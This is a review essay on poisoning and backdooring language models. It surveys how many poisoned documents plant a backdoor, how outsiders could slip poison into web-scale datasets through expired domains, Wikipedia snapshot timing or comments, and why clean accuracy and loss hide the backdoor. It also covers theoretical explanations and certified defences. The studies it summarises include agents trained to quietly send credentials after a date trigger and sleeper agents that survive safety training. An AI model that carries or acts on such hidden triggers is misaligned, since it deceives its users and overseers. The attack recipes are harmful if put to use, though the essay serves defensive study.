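Poison that contains no visible error is harder to remove. *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (2026) describes mixing 100 harmless-looking examples with 1,900 clean ones, then applying data selection, which keeps only the highest-rated examples. Much of the poison remained even when selection discarded up to 90% of the data, and the fine-tuned models became substantially less safe.

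Who can plant poison depends on the stage of training at which it enters. Anyone who can publish on the web may be able to get text into pretraining data. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, list attacks on later stages, including instruction data, preference data and the fine-tuning of agents (models that carry out actions on a computer). Those attacks need access that an ordinary web user lacks, but that a dishonest contractor or someone who uploads a dataset to a public repository might have. The company or person who publishes a model controls every stage.

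### Counting documents instead of percentages

Researchers used to describe the strength of an attack by its poison fraction, the share of the training data that the attacker controls. In 2024 Yiming Zhang and colleagues planted several backdoors by controlling 0.1% of the pretraining data. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% would be 260 million poisoned tokens. Larger models train on more text, so these attacks seemed to get harder as models grew.

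Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested that assumption by fixing the number of poisoned documents instead. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard estimate of the most efficient ratio. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice as much text, so the datasets ranged from 6 to 260 billion tokens. They tested each of these eight combinations with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random, and used three random seeds for each setup, for a total of 72 models.

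The poisoned documents were meant to make a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then random tokens. The researchers measured success by comparing the perplexity of a model's output with and without the trigger. An increase of 50 meant the text was visibly broken.

The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, raising perplexity by more than 200, but at none with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the usual training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Models of different sizes acquired the backdoor after training on similar numbers of poisoned documents, although the larger ones had processed far more clean text by then.

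Souly and colleagues also tested whether this held for attacks that didn't produce gibberish. They resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model from its halfway point and planted a trigger that made it switch from English to German. They varied the poison fraction from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. Starting about a quarter of the way through pretraining, halfway or almost at the end made little difference, but each poisoned example was less effective when many were packed into the same batch.

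### The same pattern in fine-tuning

In another set of experiments, the aim was a model that refuses harmful requests unless they include a trigger. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on datasets of different sizes, and a hundredfold increase in clean data barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. They summarised the results with a fitted formula, in which n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples:

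success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

By this formula, a success rate of 80% takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The researchers warn that slightly different data could have produced a different formula, so its exact shape matters much less than how weakly the number of poisoned examples needed depends on the size of the dataset.

When researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service to switch to German, 50 to 90 planted examples were enough for a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. But with the smallest dataset, changing only the learning rate raised the number needed from 20 to 90.

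Further training on clean data weakened the backdoors. When the researchers put all the poison at the start of fine-tuning and followed it with 100,000 clean examples, the Llama backdoor almost disappeared. In Pythia, the switch to German faded slowly during more clean pretraining. How fast it faded depended on how the researchers had mixed the poison into the batches, but they had too few cases to find a rule.

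These are simple behaviours, and a model with 13 billion parameters is far smaller than the leading commercial ones. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) rightly points out that producing gibberish is very different from stealing data, so the result does not show that 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complex rule for stealing information.

### Harder behaviours and larger numbers

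Two tests from autumn 2026 came closer to that case. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned agents to behave normally until the system date reaches 2026. From then on, the agents still do what the user asks, but they also send the user's credentials to the attacker, who in this scenario is the model's publisher. Their replies mention only the legitimate work.

To find out how much poisoned data it takes to install a backdoor, the researchers fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times, varying the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. They counted the backdoor as installed if it worked on at least 90% of triggered requests. Success showed no steady trend with the fraction of poisoned data but depended strongly on the number of poisoned examples. No run with fewer than 750 succeeded, even when poisoned examples made up 49% of the data, and success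 became common from about 1,000.

Near that boundary, the outcome depended on chance. Four runs with identical data had success rates ranging from 23% to 99.7%, but their final training losses were within 0.007 of one another, so a developer who watched only the loss could not have told the models apart.

Hu and colleagues planted their backdoor during pretraining, training models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text. They then turned the models into agents using clean data. The backdoor was meant to make an agent respond to a trigger with a command that would download and run the attacker's program. The most effective poison consisted of ordinary-looking documents that stated this rule as a fact. The trigger was a plausible kind of file path, which a victim might type without any help from the attacker. When poison made up 0.1% of the tokens,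 or roughly half a million documents, the largest agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of prompts, and the rate for a single attempt was 50.9%. Poison that imitated conversations reached only 3.2% in 32 attempts.

The researchers also tried 250 documents. In one run for each setting, the command never appeared at any of the three sizes.

Sun and colleagues added only 10 poisoned examples to 1,000 clean ones and fine-tuned 12 open models with between 2 and 32 billion parameters. Each model went through the data six times, so it saw poisoned examples 60 times. In the setting where each model was most vulnerable, 11 of the 12 used the planted word in more than 70% of their poems. The average over all settings was 38.8%. Repeating the word five times in each poisoned answer roughly doubled the success rate, and asking for longer texts lowered it. Model size had no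 consistent effect.

| Source | Planted behaviour | Stage | Number of poisoned examples or documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Mention a certain word in poems | Fine-tuning | 10 worked in most models at their most vulnerable settings |
| Souly and colleagues | Switch to German after a trigger | Fine-tuning | 50 to 90 worked at the usual learning rate |
| Souly and colleagues | Write gibberish after a trigger | Pretraining | 250 worked, 100 did not |
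| Pallakonda and colleagues | Secretly send credentials from a certain date | Fine-tuning | About 1,000 often worked, fewer than 750 never did |
| Hu and colleagues | Produce a malicious command after a trigger | Pretraining | About 500,000 worked in the largest model, 250 did not |

The figure of 250 is specific to one simple behaviour in one training set-up, and the meaning of "worked" differs from row to row in the table. The studies also used different models, learning rates and kinds of poison, so the table cannot show how much of the variation comes from the difficulty of the behaviour.

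A weaker claim may still be true, namely that for a given behaviour and set-up, the required number hardly grows as a developer adds clean data. The 161 runs support this, but the amount of clean data in them varied only fourfold, while Souly and colleagues varied it more than twentyfold in pretraining and a hundredfold in fine-tuning. The pretraining runs by Hu and colleagues are too noisy to settle the question. With a rarer trigger and 50,000 documents, success rates were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% in the small, medium and large models. Each model was trained once, on an amount of text roughly proportional to its size.

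If the weaker claim holds, larger datasets are easier to poison, because they have more places to hide poisoned examples and the attacker does not need more of those examples.

### When clean data strengthen a backdoor

Adding clean data can make poisoned data more effective. Clarke and colleagues instructed Qwen3-8B to answer in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in response to prompts from a user called Michael. A fresh copy of the model, fine-tuned on those lists alone, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, the model answered in German on 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and on none of the others. More training on the poisoned lists alone did not have this effect, and using twenty times as many of them produced German in at most 4% of answers.

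This was a form of subliminal learning, but the same pattern appeared without it in the experiment with old bird names. After training on 600 old names addressed to Michael, the model gave him answers that sounded as if they came from the nineteenth century at most 10% of the time. Adding 20,000 current bird names addressed to other people raised this to 71.9%. Training the digit classifier on 500 patched and mislabelled pictures made it read other patched digits as 7 in 9.8% of cases. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled pictures without the patch raised this to 60.5%.

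Clarke and colleagues suggest that clean examples of the same task help link the trait to the trigger by providing a contrast. If every training example contains both the task and the trigger, nothing in the data links the trait to the trigger rather than the task. Unrelated clean data did not produce the effect, and a minimum amount of poison was still needed. When the researchers used 100 old bird names instead of 600 in a training set of the same size, a second model showed the old-fashioned persona in only 7.7% of answers.

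For every poisoned request in their earlier Llama experiments, Souly and colleagues included a harmful request without the trigger, which the assistant refused. Pallakonda and colleagues paired each poisoned conversation with a clean copy. In both studies, the model was therefore learning when to misbehave partly from clean data. Among the credential-stealing agents, 31 of the 36 successful runs with at least as many clean as poisoned examples produced an agent that almost never misbehaved without the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 did, and the other agents often revealed the backdoor by misbehaving on ordinary requests.

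A developer who tests a suspicious batch of data by fine-tuning a model on it alone may wrongly conclude that the batch is safe, because it could still plant a backdoor when combined with the rest of the training set.

### Whether planted behaviour survives safety training

A backdoor planted in pretraining is of little use to an attacker if later training removes it. The evidence on this conflicts.

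In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned models, which they called "sleeper agents", to misbehave in response to cues such as the stated year. The misbehaviour persisted through standard safety training, especially in larger models. Yiming Zhang and colleagues instead poisoned the pretraining data. Their backdoor that made the model produce gibberish survived later training, but one that made it comply with harmful requests mostly did not.

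Souly and colleagues tried to remove their German backdoor by training the models to answer German questions in English. This reduced the backdoor's success rate almost to zero in the Pythia model. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 100 such examples greatly weakened the backdoor without eliminating it. The test favoured the defender because the new examples directly opposed the planted behaviour. A developer who did not know what an attacker had planted could not choose examples so well.

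The malicious command that Hu and colleagues planted was much more durable. It appeared for 92.0% of prompts after instruction training, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The rate also rose with size, from 13.1% in the smallest finished agent to 51.9% in the medium one. By contrast, *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) found that instruction training removed more of the effect in larger models. The poison in that study favoured one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. At the highest dose, it shifted the preferences of a 1.3-billion-parameter model by 19 percentage points, of which 2.6 remained after instruction training. In a model one twentieth of that size, the shift fell from 18.6 points to 7.4.

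These two studies measured different things, so their results don't directly contradict each other. One checked whether the model took a specific action at least once in 32 attempts, and the other measured an average shift in opinion. General instruction training may weaken a planted opinion about aircraft makers more than it weakens a planted rule about an unusual command, which never appears in the clean data. But nobody has tested that explanation, and the models in both studies were small. For now, neither defenders nor attackers can be sure whether safety training will remove poison.

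### Who can alter the data

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined how outsiders could get poison into real datasets. Many image collections are only lists of web addresses, from which each user downloads the pictures later. If the owner of one of those sites lets its domain name lapse, someone else can buy the name and replace the pictures. For $60, the researchers could have controlled 0.01% of either of two popular collections with hundreds of millions of images each. On Wikipedia, volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but the site's official snapshots used to follow a predictable schedule, so a malicious edit made just before a snapshot could end up in the permanent copy. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate from this work that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text in this way.

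Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of all ten datasets they had studied, and six have since added checks that a downloaded file matches the original.

Most pretraining text comes from ordinary websites, many of which let visitors post comments. Graf and colleagues estimated how often a planted comment would reach a training set, using a recent web crawl and the filters of one open dataset. They found comments on 3.4% of pages. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the comments they inserted into copies of those pages, and 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the filters:

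0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

About 0.13% of attempts would therefore succeed, so getting poison into 250 documents would take attempts on roughly 190,000 pages. Automated posting could handle that many. The researchers did not post anything on real sites, whose defences might stop much of the spam, and companies with stricter filters would admit less of it.

The comparison with 250 documents also makes the attack look easier than it is, because the planted comments averaged 37.5 words, while the poisoned documents that produced gibberish averaged 1,680 tokens. Some developers also use a language model to rewrite web text before training on it. In tests by Graf and colleagues, this removed nonsense attacks but preserved about two thirds of planted false claims. False claims in fluent prose therefore seem to be the more realistic danger by this route.

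It is less clear how often anyone has done this outside a laboratory. In early 2023 Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes activists who want to carry one out, and according to AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026), a Reddit group devoted to data poisoning gained 46,000 followers within months of its creation in January. AdNews also reports that coordinated misinformation once led an AI summary on the search engine DuckDuckGo to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies. But an AI search summary can draw on pages retrieved when the question is asked, so this case is not evidence that false posts changed a model's weights.

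A successful attack might also go unnoticed. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard tests after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. The finished agents never produced the malicious command on ordinary command-line tasks.

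## Why a small amount of poisoned data can be enough

Extra clean data did little to dilute the poison in experiments by Souly and colleagues. Their largest model was trained on about 600,000 clean tokens for every poisoned one, yet 250 poisoned documents worked about as well in it as in a model trained on 22 times less text. Proposed explanations range from a conjecture about training steps to small models whose equations researchers have solved exactly, and they differ on whether the number of poisoned examples or their share of the training data should matter.

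### Counting steps on poison

The simplest idea comes from experiments by Souly and colleagues, in which the attack needed more poisoned examples in total when each batch contained more of them. They conjecture that a model must take a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data before it learns the behaviour. Ten poisoned examples affect ten steps if they are in separate batches, but only one if they are all in the same batch.

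If that is right, the size of the dataset should hardly matter. Suppose 250 poisoned documents land at random in a training run. About 221 batches will contain poison if the run has 1,000 batches, about 247 if it has 10,000, and almost exactly 250 if it has 100,000. Beyond that point, more clean data only adds training steps without poison.

The conjecture depends on those clean steps not undoing the poisoned ones. Sometimes they do, as when 100,000 clean examples at the end of fine-tuning almost erased the backdoor in Llama. Souly and colleagues leave the question open, and note that the batch effect appeared only when batches held many poisoned examples, which they do not expect in a realistic attack.

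Some results from Clarke and colleagues fit the conjecture. Adding clean lists of numbers strengthened their German backdoor as long as the average batch held at least one poisoned list. Up to that point, each addition also increased the number of training steps that included some poison. Beyond it, more clean data weakened the backdoor.

But the number of steps cannot be the whole explanation, because in another of their experiments less poison had a greater effect. Every training set had 970 examples, and every run took the same number of steps. The poisoned examples showed an assistant exploiting the way its work was graded, under a system prompt that asked for this. After training on poisoned examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time under that prompt, at the worst point in training. When only a fifth of the examples were poisoned, the figure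 was 15.7%.

### A regression with two features

Clarke and colleagues turn their suggestion that clean examples provide a contrast into a very small model. It has two numbers to learn: t, how strongly it associates the trait (such as answering in German) with the task, and b, how strongly it associates the trait with the trigger. Poisoned examples contain both the task and the trigger, so they fix only the sum of t and b. Clean examples contain the task without the trigger or the trait. Training amounts to minimising:

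nₚ(1 − t − b)² + (a + q × n꜀)t² + c × b²

Here *n*ₚ and *n*꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The penalty for departing from the original model acts like *a* extra examples of the task without the trait and *c* extra examples of the trigger without the trait. Clarke and colleagues assume that *c* is much larger than *a*, because a name is a small part of a prompt and the model would have to change a lot to respond to it.

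An ordinary chat prompt may contain the trigger but not the task, so the backdoor's strength there is b. Setting the slopes to zero gives:

b = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q × n꜀))

With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give a strength, b, of only 0.03, because the model attributes almost all of the trait to the task. Adding 5,000 closely matched clean examples raises b to 0.63, and adding 100,000 raises it to 0.76.

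With unlimited clean data, b approaches nₚ/(nₚ + c), which does not depend on the size of the dataset. Half strength takes 1,500 poisoned examples whether there are a hundred thousand clean examples or a billion, because no clean example contains the trigger, so none pushes b back towards zero.

This is a simple explanation for why the number of poisoned examples needed can stay constant, but it depends on c staying fixed as the dataset grows. If a developer averages the loss over all the examples and leaves the strength of the penalty unchanged, c grows in proportion to the dataset, and the attack depends on the fraction of poisoned examples instead. In a real network, much of the penalty is implicit in the training method, and this simple model does not include how it changes with the amount of data.

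The formula also fails in one case that Clarke and colleagues tested. Without clean data, it keeps b below about 0.03 however much poison there is, but Google's small model Gemma-3-4b-it learned to answer in German from 50,000 poisoned lists alone. The formula doesn't include the optimiser either, yet Gemma never learned to answer in German when trained with plain gradient descent instead of AdamW.

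### When a single example is enough

*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) extends the same reasoning to a single poisoned example. According to the paper, most earlier bounds on backdoors were of little use when poison is rare, because the error they allowed grew with the size of the dataset. Manoj and Blum had proved that a fixed number of poisoned examples can be enough when clean data leave some directions of the input space unused, but that number could be very large.

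An unused direction might be a pixel that is black in every picture. Consider a linear classifier that gives each input x the score f · x and minimises:

½|f|² + C × sum of max(0, 1 − y × (f · x))

The label y is 1 or −1, and C sets how much each example counts against the penalty on large weights. The attacker adds one example with the label 1 at a distance r along the unused direction. Until its score reaches 1, this example pushes the weight in that direction up with a force of C × r, and only the penalty pushes back, with a force equal to the weight. The two forces would balance at a weight of C × r, which would give the example a score of C × r². If r is greater than 1/√C, that score is above 1, so the classifier is certain to learn the poisoned example.

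The condition does not depend on the number of clean examples. Clean inputs have a value of zero in the poisoned direction, so poisoning does not change their scores. To use the backdoor, the attacker adds a large enough multiple of the poisoned example to an input.

If clean data do vary in the chosen direction, they can counteract the poison. The guarantee then requires a trigger strength of roughly n × τ × R, where n is the number of training examples, R is the greatest length of a clean input, and τ bounds how closely any clean input lines up with the poison. Ten times as much data therefore requires a trigger ten times as strong. This is the worst case, and much weaker poison succeeded every time on standard datasets.

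Peinemann and colleagues extend the guarantee to networks with several layers, provided the layers are wide enough and the attacker knows certain limits on how the network responds. They do not examine whether a defender would notice the attack. A single training example with an extreme value is easy to find in a table of numbers, and text has no obvious equivalent because words cannot be scaled up as numbers can.

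### A neuron that learns to detect the trigger

Both arguments so far treat the model as linear. Seddik and Seddik (2026) examine what changes when the model can learn a feature in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?* Their data form two bell-shaped (Gaussian) clouds of points, one for each class, centred at μ and −μ. The attacker takes a share π of the first class, shifts each of those points by α (the trigger strength) in a direction v, and gives them the other class's label. Because π is a share of one class, the poison fraction of the whole dataset is π/2.

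The learner is a single neuron with a quadratic term:

f(x) = w · x + (β/2)(u · x)² + c

The neuron classifies a point by the sign of f. Seddik and Seddik compare two versions. In the first, β is zero and the neuron is a linear classifier, which is how a network behaves in lazy training. In the second, β can change and the direction u adapts to the data, as in feature learning.

In the linear version, the poisoned points shift the weights w by an amount proportional to πα. The trigger moves an input a distance α in the same direction, so the input's score changes in proportion to πα². To keep that change the same with less poison, the attacker must increase α in proportion to π^(−1/2).

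With feature learning, the poison creates a detector for the trigger. The best u points along the trigger, after an adjustment for noise, and training makes β negative, with magnitude proportional to πα². For a triggered input, u · x is about α, and squaring it gives another factor of α². The detector therefore changes the score by about πα⁴, so the required trigger strength α grows only as π^(−1/4) as π shrinks.

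The table gives the trigger strength, in standard deviations of the noise, needed for a 90% success rate when the clean classifier is 93% accurate. The formulas are exact only as π approaches zero.

| Share of one class poisoned, π | Strength without feature learning | Strength with feature learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25 | 6 |
| 0.01% | 251 | 19 |
| 0.0001% | 2,507 | 60 |

In the bottom row, the attacker uses 1/10,000 as much poison as in the top row, and the trigger has to be 100 times stronger without feature learning but only 10 times stronger with it. An auditor who assumed lazy training would greatly overestimate how visible the trigger has to be.

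The detector doesn't have to match the trigger closely. At a π of 0.01%, it becomes the easier route for the attacker once u's overlap with the trigger is about a tenth of its maximum. When Seddik and Seddik trained all the parameters by gradient descent, u reached 60% to 95% of that maximum. A direction fixed at random in 10,000 dimensions would typically reach about 1%, so a network with frozen random features gains almost nothing from its quadratic term.

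Clean accuracy hardly changes in either version, so a developer who monitors it would not notice the poisoning. The poison shifts the boundary slightly towards one class, so the classifier makes a few more mistakes on that class and a few fewer on the other. Because the classes are symmetrical, these changes cancel near the best boundary, except for a remainder proportional to π², which is one in a hundred million when π is 0.01%.

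Seddik and Seddik also tested the theory on points drawn from Gaussian clouds fitted to image data, rather than on the images themselves. With 1% of one class of handwritten digits poisoned and a trigger strength of 1, the attack succeeded 97% of the time with feature learning and 15% without it. The fitted exponents were close to −1/4 and −1/2, but these tests did not include values of π below 1%. Separately, a neural network needed a weaker trigger when it learned features than when it trained lazily, at every poison fraction they tried.

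### A fixed number or a fixed share

Seddik and Seddik describe their result as consistent with the near-constant number of poisoned documents needed to attack language models, and as a possible mechanism for it, but the connection is looser than that suggests. If the number of poisoned documents stays the same while the text grows 22-fold, the poisoned fraction π falls 22-fold, and the trigger must be 4.7 times stronger without feature learning, or 2.2 times stronger with it. Souly and colleagues did not strengthen their trigger for larger models. With a fixed trigger, both versions of the neuron require a fixed π, so the number of poisoned documents would have to grow in proportion to the dataset.

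A larger language model might represent the same phrase more strongly, which could explain the missing factor of 2.2. The theory has nothing that corresponds to the size of a language model, so it cannot confirm or rule out this explanation.

The models give different answers largely because of what they assume about clean data.

| Model | Clean data in the trigger's direction | Poison needed as clean data grow |
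|---|---|---|
| Clarke and colleagues | None | A fixed number, if the penalty stays fixed |
| Peinemann and colleagues, unused direction | None | One example of fixed strength |
| Peinemann and colleagues, used direction | Some | One example, with strength growing in proportion to the dataset |
| Seddik and Seddik | Ordinary noise | A fixed share, or a smaller share with a stronger trigger |

The rows with no clean data in the trigger's direction seem to better describe a rare phrase in a language model's training text. Ordinary documents don't contain the phrase, so they do little to correct what the model has learned about it. This is probably the best explanation so far for why the number of poisoned documents needed is nearly constant.

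The rarity of the trigger cannot be the whole explanation, however. In one set of runs, Hu and colleagues also used a rare string as the trigger and trained the model to respond with malicious commands. When poison made up 0.1% of the tokens, the finished 4-billion-parameter agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts for 20% of prompts. With 2,500 poisoned documents, the figure was 1.4%. Even with a trigger that clean data rarely contain, a small number of documents was not enough to plant this behaviour reliably.

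### Stronger triggers can weaken an attack

In the models above, a stronger trigger always helps the attacker, who can use the same strength during and after training. In practice, the trigger's strength after training is often limited, for example by the size of a sticker on a road sign. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) therefore keeps the trigger's strength after training fixed and varies only its strength in the training data. The paper studies linear models in which the number of input dimensions is comparable to the number of training examples.

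For a model trained with squared error, and a trigger unrelated to the difference between the classes, the weight along the trigger's direction is approximately:

weight = Aα / (B + Cα²)

A, B and C depend on the data, the poison fraction and the training settings. The weight rises with α until α = √(B/C), then falls. A training trigger with half or twice the best strength gives 80% of the peak weight, and one with ten times the best strength gives about 20%.

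Training with a very strong trigger can weaken the attack because strongly marked examples are easy to fit. If the trigger strength α is very large, even a tiny weight along the trigger gives a poisoned example the label the attacker wants, so training doesn't need to increase that weight further. A weaker trigger requires a larger weight, which then also responds to the modest trigger the attacker can use later. Clean accuracy also rises with α because the model has to change less to fit the poisoned examples.

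Rare poison is much less effective under these conditions. In the formula, when the poison fraction is small, the best training strength is proportional to the inverse square root of the fraction, and the peak weight is proportional to its square root. With 10,000 times less poison, the best training trigger is 100 times stronger, but the fixed trigger has only a hundredth of its former effect. In a linear model, an attacker with a limited trigger therefore cannot compensate for a tiny poison fraction. Neither Flynn and colleagues nor Seddik and Seddik determine whether feature learning would change this.

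Flynn and colleagues found the same rise and fall in ResNet-18, a standard image network, with 5% of the data poisoned and a two-by-two-pixel trigger. They also found that the attack worked best when the trigger lay in a direction along which clean pictures varied little. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) had similarly concluded that the best direction is the one in which clean data thin out fastest. The formulas of Seddik and Seddik are consistent with this, because the required strength is proportional to the spread of clean data along the trigger, but their commentary states the reverse.

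### How much poison harms ordinary performance

Poison can also make a model slightly worse at everything, which might give an attack away. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, measured this by training language models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text mixed with gibberish or unwanted French. They ignored the success of the backdoor and compared each model's perplexity on clean text with that of a matching clean model:

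Δ = (poisoned model's perplexity / clean model's perplexity) − 1

A smooth theory gives a specific prediction for Δ. Suppose the clean loss near its minimum is ½hθ², where θ is the distance from the best parameter value and h is the curvature. If a fraction ε of the data is poison whose loss has slope g in θ, the new minimum is at about θ = −εg/h, where the clean loss is ε²g²/(2h). Halving the poison should therefore cut the damage to a quarter. Halder and colleagues prove that the same holds for any number of parameters, provided the loss is smooth and the clean model is at a true minimum. The π² in the neuron's clean accuracy comes from the same kind of cancellation.

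In the trained models, however, the damage approximately followed a power law, Δ ≈ Cεᵃ, with a fractional exponent a that varied with model size and training length. Stopping training before the loss reaches its minimum adds a term proportional to ε, which could explain an exponent of 1 but not a fractional one.

Halder and colleagues get fractional exponents from heavy-tailed data, in which rare examples have very large values. In their solvable model, each training example gives information about only one of the model's weights, and the chance that its value U exceeds t is t^(−q). If q is 3, one example in 1,000 has a value above 10. The learner limits the influence of extreme examples by capping them at a level T. A higher cap preserves more of the information in rare clean examples but lets each poisoned example do more harm. The smooth argument fails because the best cap depends on how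 much poison there is.

The exponent then depends on how much data there is per weight. Suppose first that each weight has only a few examples. Most weights receive no poison at all, but a small share of them, proportional to ε, receive a poisoned example that moves them by about T. Leaving out constants, the total damage is:

damage = T^(−q) + εT²

The first term is the clean information that the cap removes. The total is smallest when the two terms are about equal, which happens when T is ε^(−1/(q+2)). The damage is then proportional to ε^(q/(q+2)).

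If each weight has a very large number of examples, every weight receives some poison, but clean data dilute it. The two errors now add up within each weight before squaring:

damage = (T^(−(q−1)) + εT)²

The best cap is ε^(−1/q), and the damage is proportional to ε^(2−2/q). The mathematical difference is whether the data per weight grows without limit before or after the poison fraction shrinks. The table shows how much the choice matters when q is 3.

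| Setting | Exponent | Reduction in damage with 100 times less poison |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth theory | 2 | 10,000 times |
| Heavy tails, unlimited data per weight | 1.33 | 464 times |
| Heavy tails, limited data per weight | 0.6 | 16 times |

Simulations matched both heavy-tailed formulas for values of q from 1.5 to 4. If an exponent below 1 held in a real model, small amounts of poison would do more damage than their share of the data suggests, and a careful comparison with a clean model might reveal the damage. But an exponent does not give the size of the damage, and few developers have a matching clean model.

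### The distance from a transformer

Halder and colleagues come closest to connecting their theory with real training. They suggest that limited training time has a similar effect to their learner's cap on data, which nobody applies to language models. Gradient descent learns quickly in directions where the loss is steeply curved and slowly where it is nearly flat, so stopping at a given time leaves the flattest directions unlearned. In a model with 168 million parameters, they found evidence that the flatness of these directions is heavy-tailed. Their account also allows for exponents that drift during training.

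The weakest part of this explanation is its assumption about when training stops. The fractional exponent appears only if training stops near the point where the clean signal still to be learned balances the influence of the poison. That point moves as the poison fraction changes, and Halder and colleagues assume, without showing it, that their runs ended near it. They also warn that the power law may not extend to very small poison fractions, which matter most for a stealthy attack.

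The backdoor theories are further from describing transformers. They represent a trigger as a fixed direction in the input and the planted behaviour as one changed label or one trait. In a transformer, the trigger is a phrase, and training determines how strongly the network represents it. Measuring that strength in models of different sizes would test whether it grows by roughly the factor of 2.2 that the quadratic neuron requires.

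These simple models also leave out chance. For given data, the two-feature regression, the linear models and the quadratic neuron (once its direction u is fixed) each have a single best solution, but the credential-stealing agents that Pallakonda and colleagues trained on identical data varied widely. Once the backdoor had taken hold in those agents, the number of poisoned examples did not determine how strong it was. In the quadratic neuron, by contrast, the backdoor's success rate grows gradually with the amount of poison. At a clean accuracy of 93%, reaching a 90% success rate takes about 4.5 times as much poison as reaching 50%.

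The most practical gap in these theories is that none of them lets us predict, from the planted behaviour alone, whether an attacker will need ten poisoned examples or half a million. In the regression model, the number depends on the constant c, which Clarke and colleagues chose for illustration.

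## What can be proved about resistance to poisoned data

A developer who cannot predict how many poisoned examples an attack needs could still rely on a proof that attacks below a certain size will fail. Such proofs exist, but only for narrow properties, small models or a handful of poisoned examples. Researchers have also proved that no defender can withstand or detect certain attacks, though several of these results depend on unproved assumptions from cryptography.

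### What a certificate guarantees

A certificate might prove, for instance, that no change to ten training examples can alter the label a classifier gives to one picture. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) considers two kinds of attacker. A bounded attacker can change a certain number of examples slightly, for instance by adjusting pixels or flipping labels. An unbounded attacker can replace them with anything, and so is more like someone who publishes web pages.

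A certification method is sound if it never certifies a false property, and complete if it certifies every true one. Soundness is essential, but most methods give up completeness to save computation, so a model they fail to certify may still be safe.

Every certificate also holds only up to a set amount of poisoning. A proof that covers ten poisoned examples guarantees nothing against eleven, and a developer rarely knows how many an attacker has planted.

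### Splitting the data and taking a vote

One kind of certificate requires no knowledge of how networks learn. In a method Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi described in 2020, the developer splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each, and has the models vote on every answer. A fixed rule assigns each document to a part based only on that document's contents, so an added document affects only one model.

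Suppose 50 models vote 35 to 15 for an answer. At worst, each poisoned document moves one vote from the winner to the runner-up. The answer therefore withstands nine such documents, which would leave the vote at 26 to 24, but a tenth would produce a tie.

The same reasoning applies if the training data already contain up to nine poisoned documents. Removing them would not change a 35 to 15 result, so the attacker cannot have caused it. This holds for any input, including one with a trigger that nobody has discovered.

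Guaranteeing an answer against 250 poisoned documents, the number that planted a backdoor in every model Souly and colleagues tested, would require a margin of more than 500 votes, and so at least 501 models in complete agreement. Their largest training run used 260 billion tokens, which would give each of 501 models about 520 million. At the same ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a network with 26 million parameters, whereas theirs had 13 billion. The developer would also have to run all 501 models for every answer. For a chatbot, the models would have to agree on each token, and models trained on different text often produce different words.

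The method is probably much safer in practice than the certificate shows, because the proof assumes that a single document can take over a model. That can happen in the linear models that Peinemann and colleagues studied, but 100 documents were not enough to plant the gibberish backdoor in any model that Souly and colleagues trained. If someone could prove that changing one model's vote takes at least 100 documents, the 35 to 15 result would withstand 999 poisoned documents instead of nine. Nobody can prove this for a neural network, because the proof would require a theory of what a model can learn from a few examples.

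### Limiting the effect of each example

Computer scientists designed differential privacy, a property of training methods, to protect the people whose records are in a dataset. It limits how much any one record can affect the trained model, so the model cannot reveal much about any one person. The same limit means that a single poisoned example cannot do much harm.

The definition applies to training methods that involve chance. Take any two datasets A and B that differ in one example, and any set S of possible outcomes. The method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if:

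Pr(outcome in S, training on A) ≤ e^ε × Pr(outcome in S, training on B) + δ

A smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee, and δ allows for a small probability of failure. A common way to satisfy the definition is to cap the size of each example's gradient and add random noise at every training step.

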